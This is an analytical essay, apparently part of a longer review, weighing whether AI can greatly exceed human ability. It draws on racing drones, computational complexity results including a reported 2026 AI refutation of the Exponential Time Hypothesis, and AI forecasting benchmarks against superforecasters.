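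Autonomous drones have flown faster than human champions on some courses, but they do not yet win reliably. In the January final, the drone flew fast despite the deadlines, but it lost the deciding race because it could not deal with the consequences of a crash.

### When speed and preparation do not help

The argument from modelling is stronger when a decision depends on an event that nobody can hurry. Suppose that both agents in the earlier example must wait 20 seconds for a test result and can think while they wait. Each loses 0.02 per second, or 0.40 in total. By the time the result arrives, the slow thinker has reached a quality of 0.86 and the fast one almost 1, which cuts the fast thinker's lead from 0.42 to 0.14. A wait of 40 seconds reduces it to 0.02. A doctor waiting two days for a bacterial culture and a scientist whose experiment takes a year are both in this position. The wait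 gives the slow thinker time to catch up, so an agent that does better afterwards must have something besides speed, such as a better model or better use of the result.

A simulator can sometimes replace the wait, but only as far as it is accurate. Bahnam and colleagues found that their drones' real completion times closely matched the average times in simulation. The simulator was worse at predicting crashes, because it did not accurately represent errors in how the drone estimated its position from camera images. The team therefore had to fly the drones to find out how often they would crash.

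Preparation has a different weakness, since it may not fit the situation. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that Swift can fail if the light changes how the course looks, and note that human pilots cope much better with such changes. They also had not trained Swift to recover after a crash, whereas a human pilot can crash at full speed and carry on if the drone still works. The Delft drone relied on the gates being rectangular, but people can adapt to a new shape without training. It also could not detect other drones, and in a race with three of them it flew into one.

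Some of these problems were still unsolved in January 2026. In *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي*, Khaleej Times' Arabic report on the final, a researcher from the losing team explained that her team's drone, unlike Kim, could not recover after a collision. Unfamiliar lighting could affect its camera, and turbulence from a nearby drone could disturb its sensors and make it lose control. Kim had often let the drone take the lead early in a race while he flew clean lines through the gates, which helped him when it began to crash.

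An agent whose preparation doesn't fit the situation has to work out what to do on the spot, so the deadline matters again. An agent with only a trained network and no way to reason further may not be able to do this at all. But people have the same problem. A driver who has never skidded on ice has about a second to work out what to do, and often gets it wrong.

Broader training can also make unfamiliar situations rarer. The Delft team randomly varied the simulated drone's physical properties during training. For most of its networks, it varied most of these properties by 40 per cent or more. On the fastest real lap, the forces on the drone sometimes differed from the standard model by more than 30 per cent, but the network kept control. The drone also completed the course on a flight when interference corrupted half of its camera images. The software ignored the damaged parts and used its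 model of the drone's motion until a usable image arrived.

This kind of training works for variations that the designers can describe in advance, but it doesn't guarantee good performance on ones they did not think of, as the weaknesses of superhuman Go programs show. A machine will handle such surprises better if it can also learn or reason while in use. The failures of the racing drones are therefore good evidence against relying on amortised computation alone, but they do not show that a machine that combines it with learning or reasoning in use cannot surpass humans.

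### Does a narrow channel lead to better models?

Neil Lawrence's argument about communication raises the possibility that a machine's speed could itself be a disadvantage. In *Living Together* (2017), Lawrence proposed that a fundamental property of any intelligence is its *embodiment factor*:

$$\text{embodiment factor} = \frac{\text{compute power}}{\text{communication bandwidth}}$$

An agent with a very high factor can work out far more than it can tell anyone, and at the extreme it is completely "locked in". An agent with a very low factor can share everything it computes. Lawrence suggests that such an agent, much like a sensor, is hardly distinct from whoever receives the information.

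People are much closer to the locked-in extreme than computers are. *The Human Visual System Can Inspire New Interaction Paradigms for LLMs* (2025), which draws on Lawrence's later work, estimates that humans communicate at thousands of bits a minute and machines at billions. A person communicating at 2,000 bits a minute would need over eight hours to pass on a million bits, very roughly the information in a novel, while a machine communicating at two billion bits a minute would need 0.03 seconds.

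Lawrence thinks this communication bottleneck, which machines lack, forces people to build rich models. A few words are enough only if the speaker can guess what the listener already knows, so each needs a model of the other, whereas two computers can exchange all their data.

The embodiment factor does not itself limit intelligence. Because it is a ratio, two agents can have the same factor even if one has a million times the computing power and bandwidth of the other. Adding processors to a machine without improving its connections also raises its factor. Engineers already build narrow channels into their systems. Swift's perception system reduced the camera's images to a short list of numbers describing the drone's state, and its control network had to fly the drone using only those numbers.

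Language models may also acquire human models without having had a human's bottleneck. Lawrence calls them "human-analogue machines" because they learn a reflection of us from what we have written. Genewein and colleagues ask whether a system trained this way could form concepts that people have not. They call the possible obstacle to this the *abstraction barrier* and credit the idea to their co-author Alexander Lerchner, who argues that computation alone cannot discover basic new concepts because something that experiences the world must first connect physical reality to symbols.

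To illustrate the barrier, Genewein and colleagues imagine a language model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge that existed before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could derive general relativity or quantum mechanics without concepts such as universal gravitation and electromagnetism. This is plausible, but people who had only those texts and could make no new observations would probably fail too. The example may therefore show a need to observe the world more than a difference between machines and people. Genewein and colleagues also suggest that learning by interaction may be necessary to overcome the barrier, and that collectives of AI systems might surpass people even if the barrier kept each system near the human level.

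AlphaZero offers some evidence against a general barrier. It learned chess without human games, so it could not have copied its judgement of positions from people, yet it became far stronger than them. It also had no narrow communication channel forcing it to build good models. It did have rapid, accurate feedback, because each game against itself ended in a result. Lerchner could reply that people had already turned chess into symbols by inventing the board, the pieces and the rules. A stronger counterexample would be a machine that found useful new concepts in raw observations of the physical world, where feedback arrives much more slowly.

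## What do results about computational complexity show?

A faster machine can do more computation before a deadline, but on some problems this hardly helps, because the work required grows far more quickly than the size of the problem. Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory computational problems need, have found that several problems an ideal decision-maker would have to solve are of this kind. Their theorems are the most rigorous support for the premise that agents must act before they have thought everything through.

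### P, NP, PSPACE and undecidability

A party host's friends have each made a demand with three alternatives, such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carol", and the host wants to know whether any guest list meets every demand. Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT. Each possible guest is a *variable*, which is either true or false, each demand is a *clause*, and all the clauses together are a *formula*.

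Anyone can check a proposed guest list by going through the demands one at a time, but finding a list that meets them all is harder. With n possible guests there are 2ⁿ lists, so each extra guest doubles the number. A computer that tries a billion lists a second needs up to 18 minutes for 40 guests, 37 years for 60 and 40 trillion years for 100.

The class *P* contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. *NP* contains the problems for which we can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. Nobody knows whether every problem in NP is also in P, a question known as P versus NP, but most complexity theorists believe the answer is no.

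3-SAT is *NP-complete*, which means that it is in NP and we can translate every other NP problem into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore give us one for every problem in NP. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, whether or not its solutions are easy to check.

*PSPACE* contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and probably harder problems, such as whether the first player can force a win in certain board games. A winning strategy must cover every move the opponent could make, so it is usually too long to write down and check. Finally, no algorithm can solve every case of an *undecidable* problem, even with unlimited time and memory. The standard example is Turing's problem of telling which programs will eventually stop.

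Undecidability is a proven limit, but the other limits are conditional. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, or even from PSPACE, so a proof that a problem is NP-hard or PSPACE-complete rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if a widely held conjecture is true.

### Why perfect choices are hard to compute

AIXI, the agent that scores highest on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, is incomputable. It has to weigh every program that could be producing its observations. Some of these programs run forever without producing the next observation, and Turing proved that no general method can identify them, so no computer can finish the calculation. An approximation can stop running programs that take too long. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built an approximation that learned to play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a small version of Pac-Man from experience.

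Perfect reasoning is hard even when the number of possibilities is finite and the agent knows all the relevant probabilities. Bayesian inference means working out how probable something is, given the evidence. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that doing this exactly is NP-hard for networks of linked variables, which researchers use for tasks such as medical diagnosis.

To see why, suppose we toss a fair coin to decide whether each guest goes on the party list. The probability that the resulting list meets every demand is the number of good lists divided by 2ⁿ, so it is above zero exactly when a good list exists. Anyone who could always calculate such probabilities quickly could solve 3-SAT quickly.

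In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that even approximate inference is NP-hard in general. Suppose we learn that the coins produced a good list, and we want to know the probability that Ann is on it. If we could always estimate such probabilities with an error of less than one half, we could find a good list or show that none exists. If the estimate is above one half, the true probability is above zero, so some good list includes Ann. Otherwise the true probability is below one, so some good list leaves her out. We put Ann on the list or leave her off accordingly, then do the same for Bob, and continue until the list is complete. If the finished list doesn't meet the demands, no good list existed.

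This proof depends on very improbable evidence. Without any evidence, we could simulate the coin tosses 10,000 times and estimate most probabilities to within about a percentage point. But if only one list in 2¹⁰⁰ is good, the simulation will practically never produce it, so we learn nothing about who is on the good list.

Planning with hidden information appears to be harder still. Suppose a doctor who cannot observe a disease directly chooses a treatment each month and then gets a positive or negative test result. Over 20 months, the doctor might have to choose after any of about a million histories of test results, and a complete plan covers them all. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best plan for a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. If the doctor could see the state of the disease, the best treatment would depend only on that state and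 the time left, and the problem would be in P. Omid Madani and colleagues showed in 1999 that with hidden information and no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable.

### What hardness leaves open

Unless P equals NP, no agent can make perfect inferences and plans quickly in every case. But the proofs apply to people as much as to machines. They would limit machines alone only if brains could solve hard cases in some way that no computer could imitate, and there is no sign that they can. A laptop can solve a difficult 3-SAT formula with 100 variables in under a second, while most people would struggle to solve it at all.

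A hardness proof also concerns how the computation required grows with the size of the problem, and it need not rule out superhuman performance at any given size. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved, without relying on any conjecture, that perfect play in a version of chess on n × n boards takes exponential time. Computers still beat every human player at ordinary chess, because they can do so without playing perfectly.

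The cases that matter in practice may also be much easier than the worst ones. Engineers use programs called SAT solvers to look for mistakes in computer chip designs, and these programs often solve formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables. A solver sets some variables and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the choices responsible and adds a clause that stops it from repeating them. This works well because chip designs are highly structured. The same solver may fail on a randomly generated formula with only a thousand variables.

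A rough answer is also often good enough. For example, a delivery company wants a short route but doesn't need the shortest one. Finding the shortest route through points on a map is NP-hard, but in the 1990s Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell found polynomial-time methods that produce a route within any chosen percentage of the shortest length.

### Walsh's argument and Yampolskiy's reply

The AI researcher Toby Walsh used complexity theory to argue against a "technological singularity", in which a machine redesigns itself and its intelligence grows exponentially until it far exceeds ours. But in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he still predicted that superhuman machines were only 30 or 40 years away.

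Walsh argues that even exponential growth in computing power is not enough for some problems. If computers double in speed every two years, a program that solves 3-SAT by trying every possibility can handle one more variable every two years. With some methods, the running time grows even faster. Trying every order in which to visit 21 places takes 21 times as long as for 20 places, so it would take nearly nine years of faster computers to do it in the same time, and longer for each further place. No increase in speed makes an undecidable problem decidable.

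Walsh accepts that much of complexity theory is about worst cases, and that AI researchers often get around them with heuristics, methods that usually work but aren't guaranteed to. But he argues that heuristics have limits too, so there will be problems that a superhuman intelligence cannot solve well, even approximately.

He is right that such limits exist. Setting each variable in a 3-SAT formula by coin toss satisfies seven eighths of the clauses on average, if each clause contains three different variables. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a noticeably larger share, even for formulas that can be satisfied completely. The same limit would apply to a superintelligence that had only polynomial time. But the limit applies to guarantees that cover every formula, and SAT solvers do far better than seven eighths on most formulas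 that come from chip designs.

Yampolskiy (2017) replied to Walsh point by point in *The Singularity May Be Near*. On complexity, Yampolskiy's main answer is that a machine does not have to solve undecidable problems to be superintelligent, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. If Walsh's argument is meant as an objection to superintelligence, this answers it.

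Yampolskiy also suggests that quantum computers, or some form of "hypercomputation", could avoid most of the limits. This is much less convincing. The standard quantum method for searching through unordered possibilities reduces 2ⁿ steps to about 2ⁿᐟ². That doubles the number of variables a search can handle, but the work still grows exponentially. Hypercomputers would calculate things that no ordinary computer can, but nobody knows how to build one.

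In earlier work that the reply quotes, Yampolskiy argued that if P differs from NP, better answers to certain problems will come only from more hardware and not from higher intelligence. The history of 3-SAT contradicts this. In 1999 Uwe Schöning published a simple algorithm for problems with n variables. It starts from random values, picks a clause that they violate, changes one of that clause's three variables at random, and repeats this up to 3n times before starting again. It needs about (4/3)ⁿ attempts, which for 100 variables is about three trillion, compared with about 10³⁰ possible assignments. This improvement came from a better method, and it is possible even if P differs from NP.

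The two also disagree about diminishing returns. Walsh points out that a system could improve itself forever and still never pass a certain level of intelligence. If the first improvement adds half the system's original intelligence, and each later one is half as large as the one before, the system never gets beyond twice its original intelligence. Yampolskiy answers that diminishing returns can also add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + .... Such growth can still be too slow to matter, since the series takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20.

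Neither series is evidence about how AI will improve. Walsh's ceiling would also be relative to the machine's starting point, which could already be above human level. On the human-proximity premise, he says there is no reason to think human intelligence is close to the limit, but also little reason to think the limit is far beyond it.

### What a thousand times more computing buys

Game-playing programs allow us to put numbers on diminishing returns. Suppose that a player has 35 possible moves at each turn, which is roughly the average in chess. To look d moves ahead, counting both players' moves, a program that searches everything must examine 35ᵈ positions. That is 35 positions for one move, 1,225 for two and 1.8 billion for six. The number of extra moves that a thousand times more computing buys is

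$$\frac{\ln 1000}{\ln 35} \approx 1.9$$

If computers double in speed every two years, it takes about 20 years to gain these two moves.

A better algorithm can gain much more. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level. It then considers a second move and finds that the opponent can answer it by capturing a queen for nothing. The program can reject the second move without examining the other 34 replies, because the first move is better. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, always gives the same result as a full search. If the program always examines the best moves first, it needs to examine only about 35ᵈᐟ² positions to look d moves ahead.

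| Positions examined | Depth of full search | Depth with ideal alpha-beta pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | 6 moves | about 12 moves |
| 1.8 trillion | 7.9 moves | about 16 moves |
| 1.8 quadrillion | 9.9 moves | about 20 moves |

Alpha-beta pruning therefore doubles the depth for the same work. Going from six moves to 12 with faster hardware alone would require a computer 1.8 billion times as fast.

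No program achieves the ideal, because it would have to examine the best move first, and finding that move is the purpose of the search. If a program examines moves in random order, the exponent is about three quarters of d, and 1.8 billion positions are enough to look about eight moves ahead. The better it predicts which moves are good, the closer it gets to 12. A program that predicts this well can also ignore moves that merely look bad, as AlphaZero did, at the risk of missing a good one.

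So adding computing power to a fixed method brings quickly diminishing returns, but this does not limit what a better method could do. It also does not show how much seeing an extra move ahead helps. A player who sees two moves further than the opponent may win most of the games between them.

### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

The results so far allow machines to be better than people even though nothing can be perfect. Iris van Rooij and colleagues go further in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They claim to have proved that nobody can build a human-like AI in a feasible amount of time by training it on examples of human behaviour.

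Van Rooij and colleagues define a problem they call *AI-by-Learning*, in which an imagined engineer can use any learning method and has access to perfect data. Each data point pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The engineer has to find a program, no longer than a given length, that behaves in a human-like way more often than random choice would. The improvement over chance can be small, as long as it does not become negligible when the situations get more complex.

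Their proof compares it with a problem called *Perfect-vs-Chance*, in which we are given examples of yes-or-no questions with their answers. We know that either some short program answers every question correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and we have to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, provided the translation from other problems may use random choices.

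An efficient method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance. We would give it the examples and test the program it produced on new ones. If the program did better than guessing, we would know that a perfect program exists, and otherwise that none does. The method would therefore give us efficient randomised algorithms for every problem in NP, but almost nobody believes such algorithms exist.

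The proof about AI-by-Learning does not show that human behaviour is too hard to learn, an objection Michael Guerzhoy made in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning Is Intractable* (2024). AI-by-Learning requires a method that works for any distribution of situations and behaviours, and the proof shows that some distributions are too hard to learn. These include artificial ones whose pattern is about as hard to find as the message in a good code. Human behaviour is one particular distribution, and it could be easier to learn than those. Similarly, factoring whole numbers may be hard in general, but factoring a power of ten is easy.

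The proof uses no facts about people. The same reasoning applied to the positions of the planets would imply that nobody could learn to predict them, but astronomers did so centuries ago. Language models also continue human conversations much better than chance, which is all that the formal definition requires. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that conversation is only a small part of what people do, but their proof doesn't distinguish it from other behaviour.

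Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. A repaired proof would need a precise definition of "human-like", and it would have to take into account that each learning method finds some patterns more easily than others. A method that suits the patterns in human behaviour could learn them quickly and still fail on the artificial cases. Even a repaired proof would apply only to learning by imitation, and AlphaZero became better than people at chess without imitating them.

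### Two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is stronger than the conjecture that P differs from NP. Under ETH, there is a constant c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case. Trying every possibility takes about 2ⁿ steps, and researchers have found algorithms that reduce the exponent from n to about 0.39n. ETH allows further reductions, but not below cn.

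On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published a proof by one of its AI systems that ETH is false, and Anthropic published another within hours. According to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, the two companies' systems had found their proofs on the same day, 16 October. Each proof consists of an algorithm that solves 3-SAT, and even counts the solutions, in a time of about

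$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The O stands for an unspecified constant factor. The exponent is n times a quantity that shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below cn for any fixed positive c, which is impossible if ETH is true.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains how Anthropic's version works. The algorithm turns the formula into a network in which every pair of nodes shares a string of bits. Each node has a table that assigns a number to every setting of the bits it shares. One could count the solutions by multiplying the nodes' numbers together for each setting of the whole network and adding up the products, but this would mean going through every setting.

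The algorithm instead rewrites the requirement that two nodes agree on their shared bits as a sum of simpler terms, some positive and some negative. For each term, it merges groups of nodes and then repeats the process on the smaller network. The exponent shrinks slowly because each extra level of merging multiplies it by a constant, about 0.7 in one version, but requires squaring the number of nodes. Two levels roughly halve the exponent, but if the network had 1,000 nodes before, it now needs 10¹². Halving the exponent again takes 10⁴⁸ nodes, and a third halving takes 10¹⁹².

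### Have experts confirmed the proofs?

Both companies say they checked their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a mathematical argument. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof establishes a slightly weaker time bound than the paper does, but one that still refutes ETH.

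A check in Lean is strong evidence but not conclusive. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that people still have to check the formal statement, since a computer could verify a correct proof of the wrong claim. Lean itself can also contain errors. A month and a half earlier, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) had described a bug that made Lean accept an invalid proof. A corrected version was already available, and there is no evidence that the bug affects the ETH proofs.

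Impagliazzo and Paturi are helping to organise an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted ETH in public. Paturi said in an AFP interview with the three, carried by The Standard (2026), that a company's announcement cannot replace the community's assessment. GeekWeek reports that some academics criticised OpenAI for choosing its own reviewers. But those it chose include Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, and Impagliazzo told AFP he would have much preferred a human to have disproved it.

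The reviewers do not appear to have given a verdict yet. A news report of 7 November, *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026), described it as still pending. Many researchers already treat the result as correct. Lance Fortnow wrote on 28 October, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), that he had not verified the proof but thought it safe to assume that ETH was false. By then Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler version of the proof. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, was more cautious and wrote that the algorithms refute ETH "if the reported bounds hold".

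If they do hold, they show the risk of arguing from conjectured limits. Until October 2026, many computer scientists would have agreed that ETH was a barrier no intelligence would ever break. In that case, the apparent barrier only reflected which algorithms people had found so far. The belief that P differs from NP could in principle also turn out to be wrong, but Turing's theorem could not, because it has been proved.

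### Why practice has not changed

The new algorithms are faster than the best earlier one only for enormous formulas. Even if the unspecified constant in the exponent were 1, the formula would need about 2⁵⁶⁰ variables, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

The real constant is much larger. Majdoddin estimates that Anthropic's algorithm, as published, would begin to do better than trying every possibility at about 2 to the power of 2.2 trillion variables. With improvements, he reduces this to 2 to the power of 8.6 billion. He also cites a calculation by Stefan Szeider that OpenAI's main algorithm does no better than trying every possibility until the formula has at least 2 to the power of 10.9 billion variables. The figures are much lower for formulas with only one clause per variable, but Majdoddin's best result for these is still about 2⁴²⁰ clauses.

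Majdoddin also asks whether better engineering could make the method useful. For a class of algorithms that includes Anthropic's, he finds no gain on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, a number with 1,807 digits, however well someone chooses the details. The estimate counts only the main part of the running time. It does not cover OpenAI's algorithm, which works differently, or methods nobody has invented yet. Majdoddin wrote the paper with Anthropic's Claude models, and it appeared only four days after the refutations, so the exact figures may change. But both companies say in their own papers that their algorithms are not meant to be run.

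The refutations of ETH make no difference to any formula that anyone will ever write down, and a much less dramatic advance can be more useful. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (Gaspers, 2026) presents a new algorithm for connecting all the points in a network while leaving as many of them as possible at the ends of branches. Among algorithms that use little memory, the previous fastest took about 1.8619ⁿ steps for n points, and the new one takes about 1.6991ⁿ. Both running times are exponential, so the result refutes no conjecture, but for 100 points the new algorithm needs roughly 9,000 times fewer steps, ignoring smaller factors.

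Impagliazzo told AFP that the result would affect almost no one immediately, but that improvements and generalisations usually follow a first breakthrough. He sees no security threat in the current result, though later ones might require stronger encryption. Williams thinks the result could make computing much more efficient in many areas.

### What remains conjectured

P versus NP is still open because the new algorithms are far from polynomial. They also don't help with some problems in NP. Computational Complexity gives two examples. The best algorithms for Subset Sum, the problem of choosing some of n numbers that add up to a given total, still take roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps. Those for the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through n cities, take roughly 2ⁿ. One can translate both problems into 3-SAT, but the translation adds so many variables that it cancels the gain.

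Researchers had used ETH to show that hundreds of other problems are hard. According to NDTV, citing WIRED, Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, thought around 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look. But losing the proof that a problem is hard doesn't make it easy. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that most of this work needs only small changes to rely on a weaker, older conjecture instead.

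Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed this Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) in 1990. It covers formulas with clauses of any length. If L is the length of the formula, SH says that no algorithm can always solve the problem in about

$$2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$$

steps, for any fixed ε above zero. So the exponent may be slightly smaller than L, but it cannot be as small as L⁰·⁹⁹, for example. Brunner and colleagues prove that SH is equivalent to the same claim about 3-SAT with the number of variables n in place of L.

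The table compares running times for a 3-SAT formula with n = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ variables. Each running time is 2 to the power of the number shown.

| Method | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Trying every possibility | n |
| Best algorithm before October 2026 | 0.39n |
| New algorithms, if the unspecified constant were 1 | 0.32n |
| An algorithm fast enough to refute SH, with ε = 0.01 | 0.001n |
| A polynomial-time algorithm that takes n³ steps | 3,000 |

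Even with the constant set far too low, the new algorithms are much closer in speed to trying every possibility than to an algorithm that would refute SH. They are vastly further still from running in polynomial time.

Under SH, the old hardness results are only slightly weaker. For example, ETH implied that every algorithm for finding a round trip through all the points of a flat network has an exponent of at least some constant times √n. SH implies that the exponent cannot be as small as n⁰·⁴⁹. But SH cannot separate exponents that differ only by a logarithmic factor, such as k and k log k, so some of the more precise results need a different assumption. Molter recovers several of them from a standard conjecture about how hard it is to find groups of mutually connected points in a network.

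SH is also unproven, and the refutation of ETH is a reason to be less confident in it. Brunner and colleagues already discuss which weaker hypotheses researchers could use if SH is false.

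## How close are people to the best possible performance?

Complexity theory shows that no agent can solve every hard problem, but it doesn't show how well people do on the problems they face. To test the human-proximity premise, we have to look at measured performance task by task. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Heylighen cites, have made the clearest case for the premise. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that there are relatively few real-world cognitive tasks on which AI can greatly surpass trained people.

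### Is chess an exception?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines are far better than people at chess and attribute this to speed. Chess rewards long sequences of fast calculations, which people cannot do. They think speed is irrelevant in most areas of life. In the few jobs that need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and leave people in charge of the rest.

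In many other areas, they say, much of the error comes from chance and can't be reduced, and human performance is "essentially near that limit". They make two testable predictions. AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. Nor will it meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They admit it's unclear how much to allow for minor human failings, such as a forecaster's overconfidence or a persuader's limited patience.

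They also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. This claim is easy to confuse with the human-proximity premise, but the premise is about what people can do without such help. A chess champion who copies a program's moves plays as well as the program, and this doesn't show that people are close to perfect at chess.

### The lowest possible Brier score

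Forecasting is a good place to start because we can calculate the best possible forecaster's score. Suppose a forecaster gives an event the probability f. The score for that question is (1 − f)² if the event happens and f² if it doesn't. The Brier score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. This version runs from 0 to 1, and the version used in Tetlock's tournament gives scores exactly twice as large.

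If the true probability is p, the forecaster can expect to score

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The term (f − p)² is the avoidable error, which is zero when the forecast f equals the true probability p. The term p(1 − p) is the irreducible error.

Suppose half the questions have a true probability of 0.9 and half have 0.6. The irreducible error is 0.09 for the first half and 0.24 for the second, so the best possible score is 0.165. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Someone who knows only that three quarters of the events happen, and always answers 0.75, scores 0.1875. A forecaster who scores 0.17 is therefore very close to the best possible score, even though 0.17 is much closer to 0.25 than to zero.

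This floor depends on what the forecaster knows, so it can fall even if the events themselves are no more orderly. Suppose a new opinion poll shows that half the events in the 0.6 group have a 90 per cent chance of happening and the other half have a 30 per cent chance. The irreducible error for that group falls from 0.24 to 0.15, and the best possible score on all the questions falls from 0.165 to 0.12.

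A better model can have the same effect without new data. The old data may already have contained a difference between the two kinds of event that nobody had noticed. In that case, the floor was always 0.12, and 0.165 was only the best that known methods could do. In weather forecasting, for example, neural networks improved on earlier forecasts using records that meteorologists had held for years.

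Forecasters can't tell from their own results whether they have reached the floor. Someone who gives a probability of 0.6 to every event in the mixed group will find that 60 per cent of them happen, which looks like perfect judgement. So good calibration isn't evidence that better forecasts are impossible. We learn that a score was above the floor when somebody beats it.

### AI systems and superforecasters

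ForecastBench, a continuing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and the other half concern statistics such as share prices. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that the superforecasters led the best language model by 0.017 Brier points. Models had improved by 0.015 points in about a year, so the institute expected them to match the superforecasters around November 2026.

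AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from a company called Cassi AI, divides a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions, which often require judgement about unprecedented events.

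These comparisons have a serious weakness, because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the latest systems answered different questions. The institute adjusts the scores for the difficulty of the questions, but warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the systems are competing against people who stopped taking part two years ago. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

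ForecastBench also gives its participants the market's estimate for each market question. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested whether anyone improved on that estimate. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse, and none was demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. On the 57 market questions with known outcomes, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market 0.100.

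This makes parity weak evidence that people are close to the best possible performance. A program that mostly repeats the market price will do about as well as the people who set that price, whether or not anyone could do much better. If the superforecasters' lead over the market is real, it is possible to forecast more accurately than the market price.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a fairer contest in which people and programs answer the same questions at the same time, and the programs cannot see the people's answers. Live questions also avoid a problem with earlier claims of parity. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that researchers had tested language models on questions that were already settled, so information about the outcomes could leak into the test.

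In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. On a scale where zero means the bots matched the professionals, the bots scored −1.25 points a question, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals did better on 64 per cent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

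*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap then shrank to −0.26. Neither 2026 gap is statistically significant. The best individuals are still people, though their lead is shrinking too. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

An AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. While the cup was still running, Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, warned that such results are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests. In a large field of similarly good forecasters, luck plays a large part in who comes first.

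So far these results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since AI has not clearly outperformed teams of trained people. But AI that is still improving would also match people at some point before surpassing them. The Metaculus bots went from far behind people to nearly level with them within about a year, and one more tournament can't show whether they have stopped improving.

### How much room is left in forecasting?

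In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (AGI Friday), Daniel Reeves expects AI to become only slightly better than the best human forecasters. He and his colleagues once compared prediction markets with very simple statistical models of American football, baseball and film revenues, and the markets were only slightly better. Reeves thinks most events are about as hard to predict as next month's weather, so even a very intelligent forecaster can do little more than apply the obvious rule of thumb.

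Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sport is a misleading example, because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Nobody would watch if the result were obvious. The markets in Reeves's sports data beat a constant forecast of 50 per cent by 0.04 Brier points, while Metaculus professionals beat it by 0.13 points on mostly geopolitical questions. World events are therefore more predictable than football matches, though this doesn't show how predictable they are.

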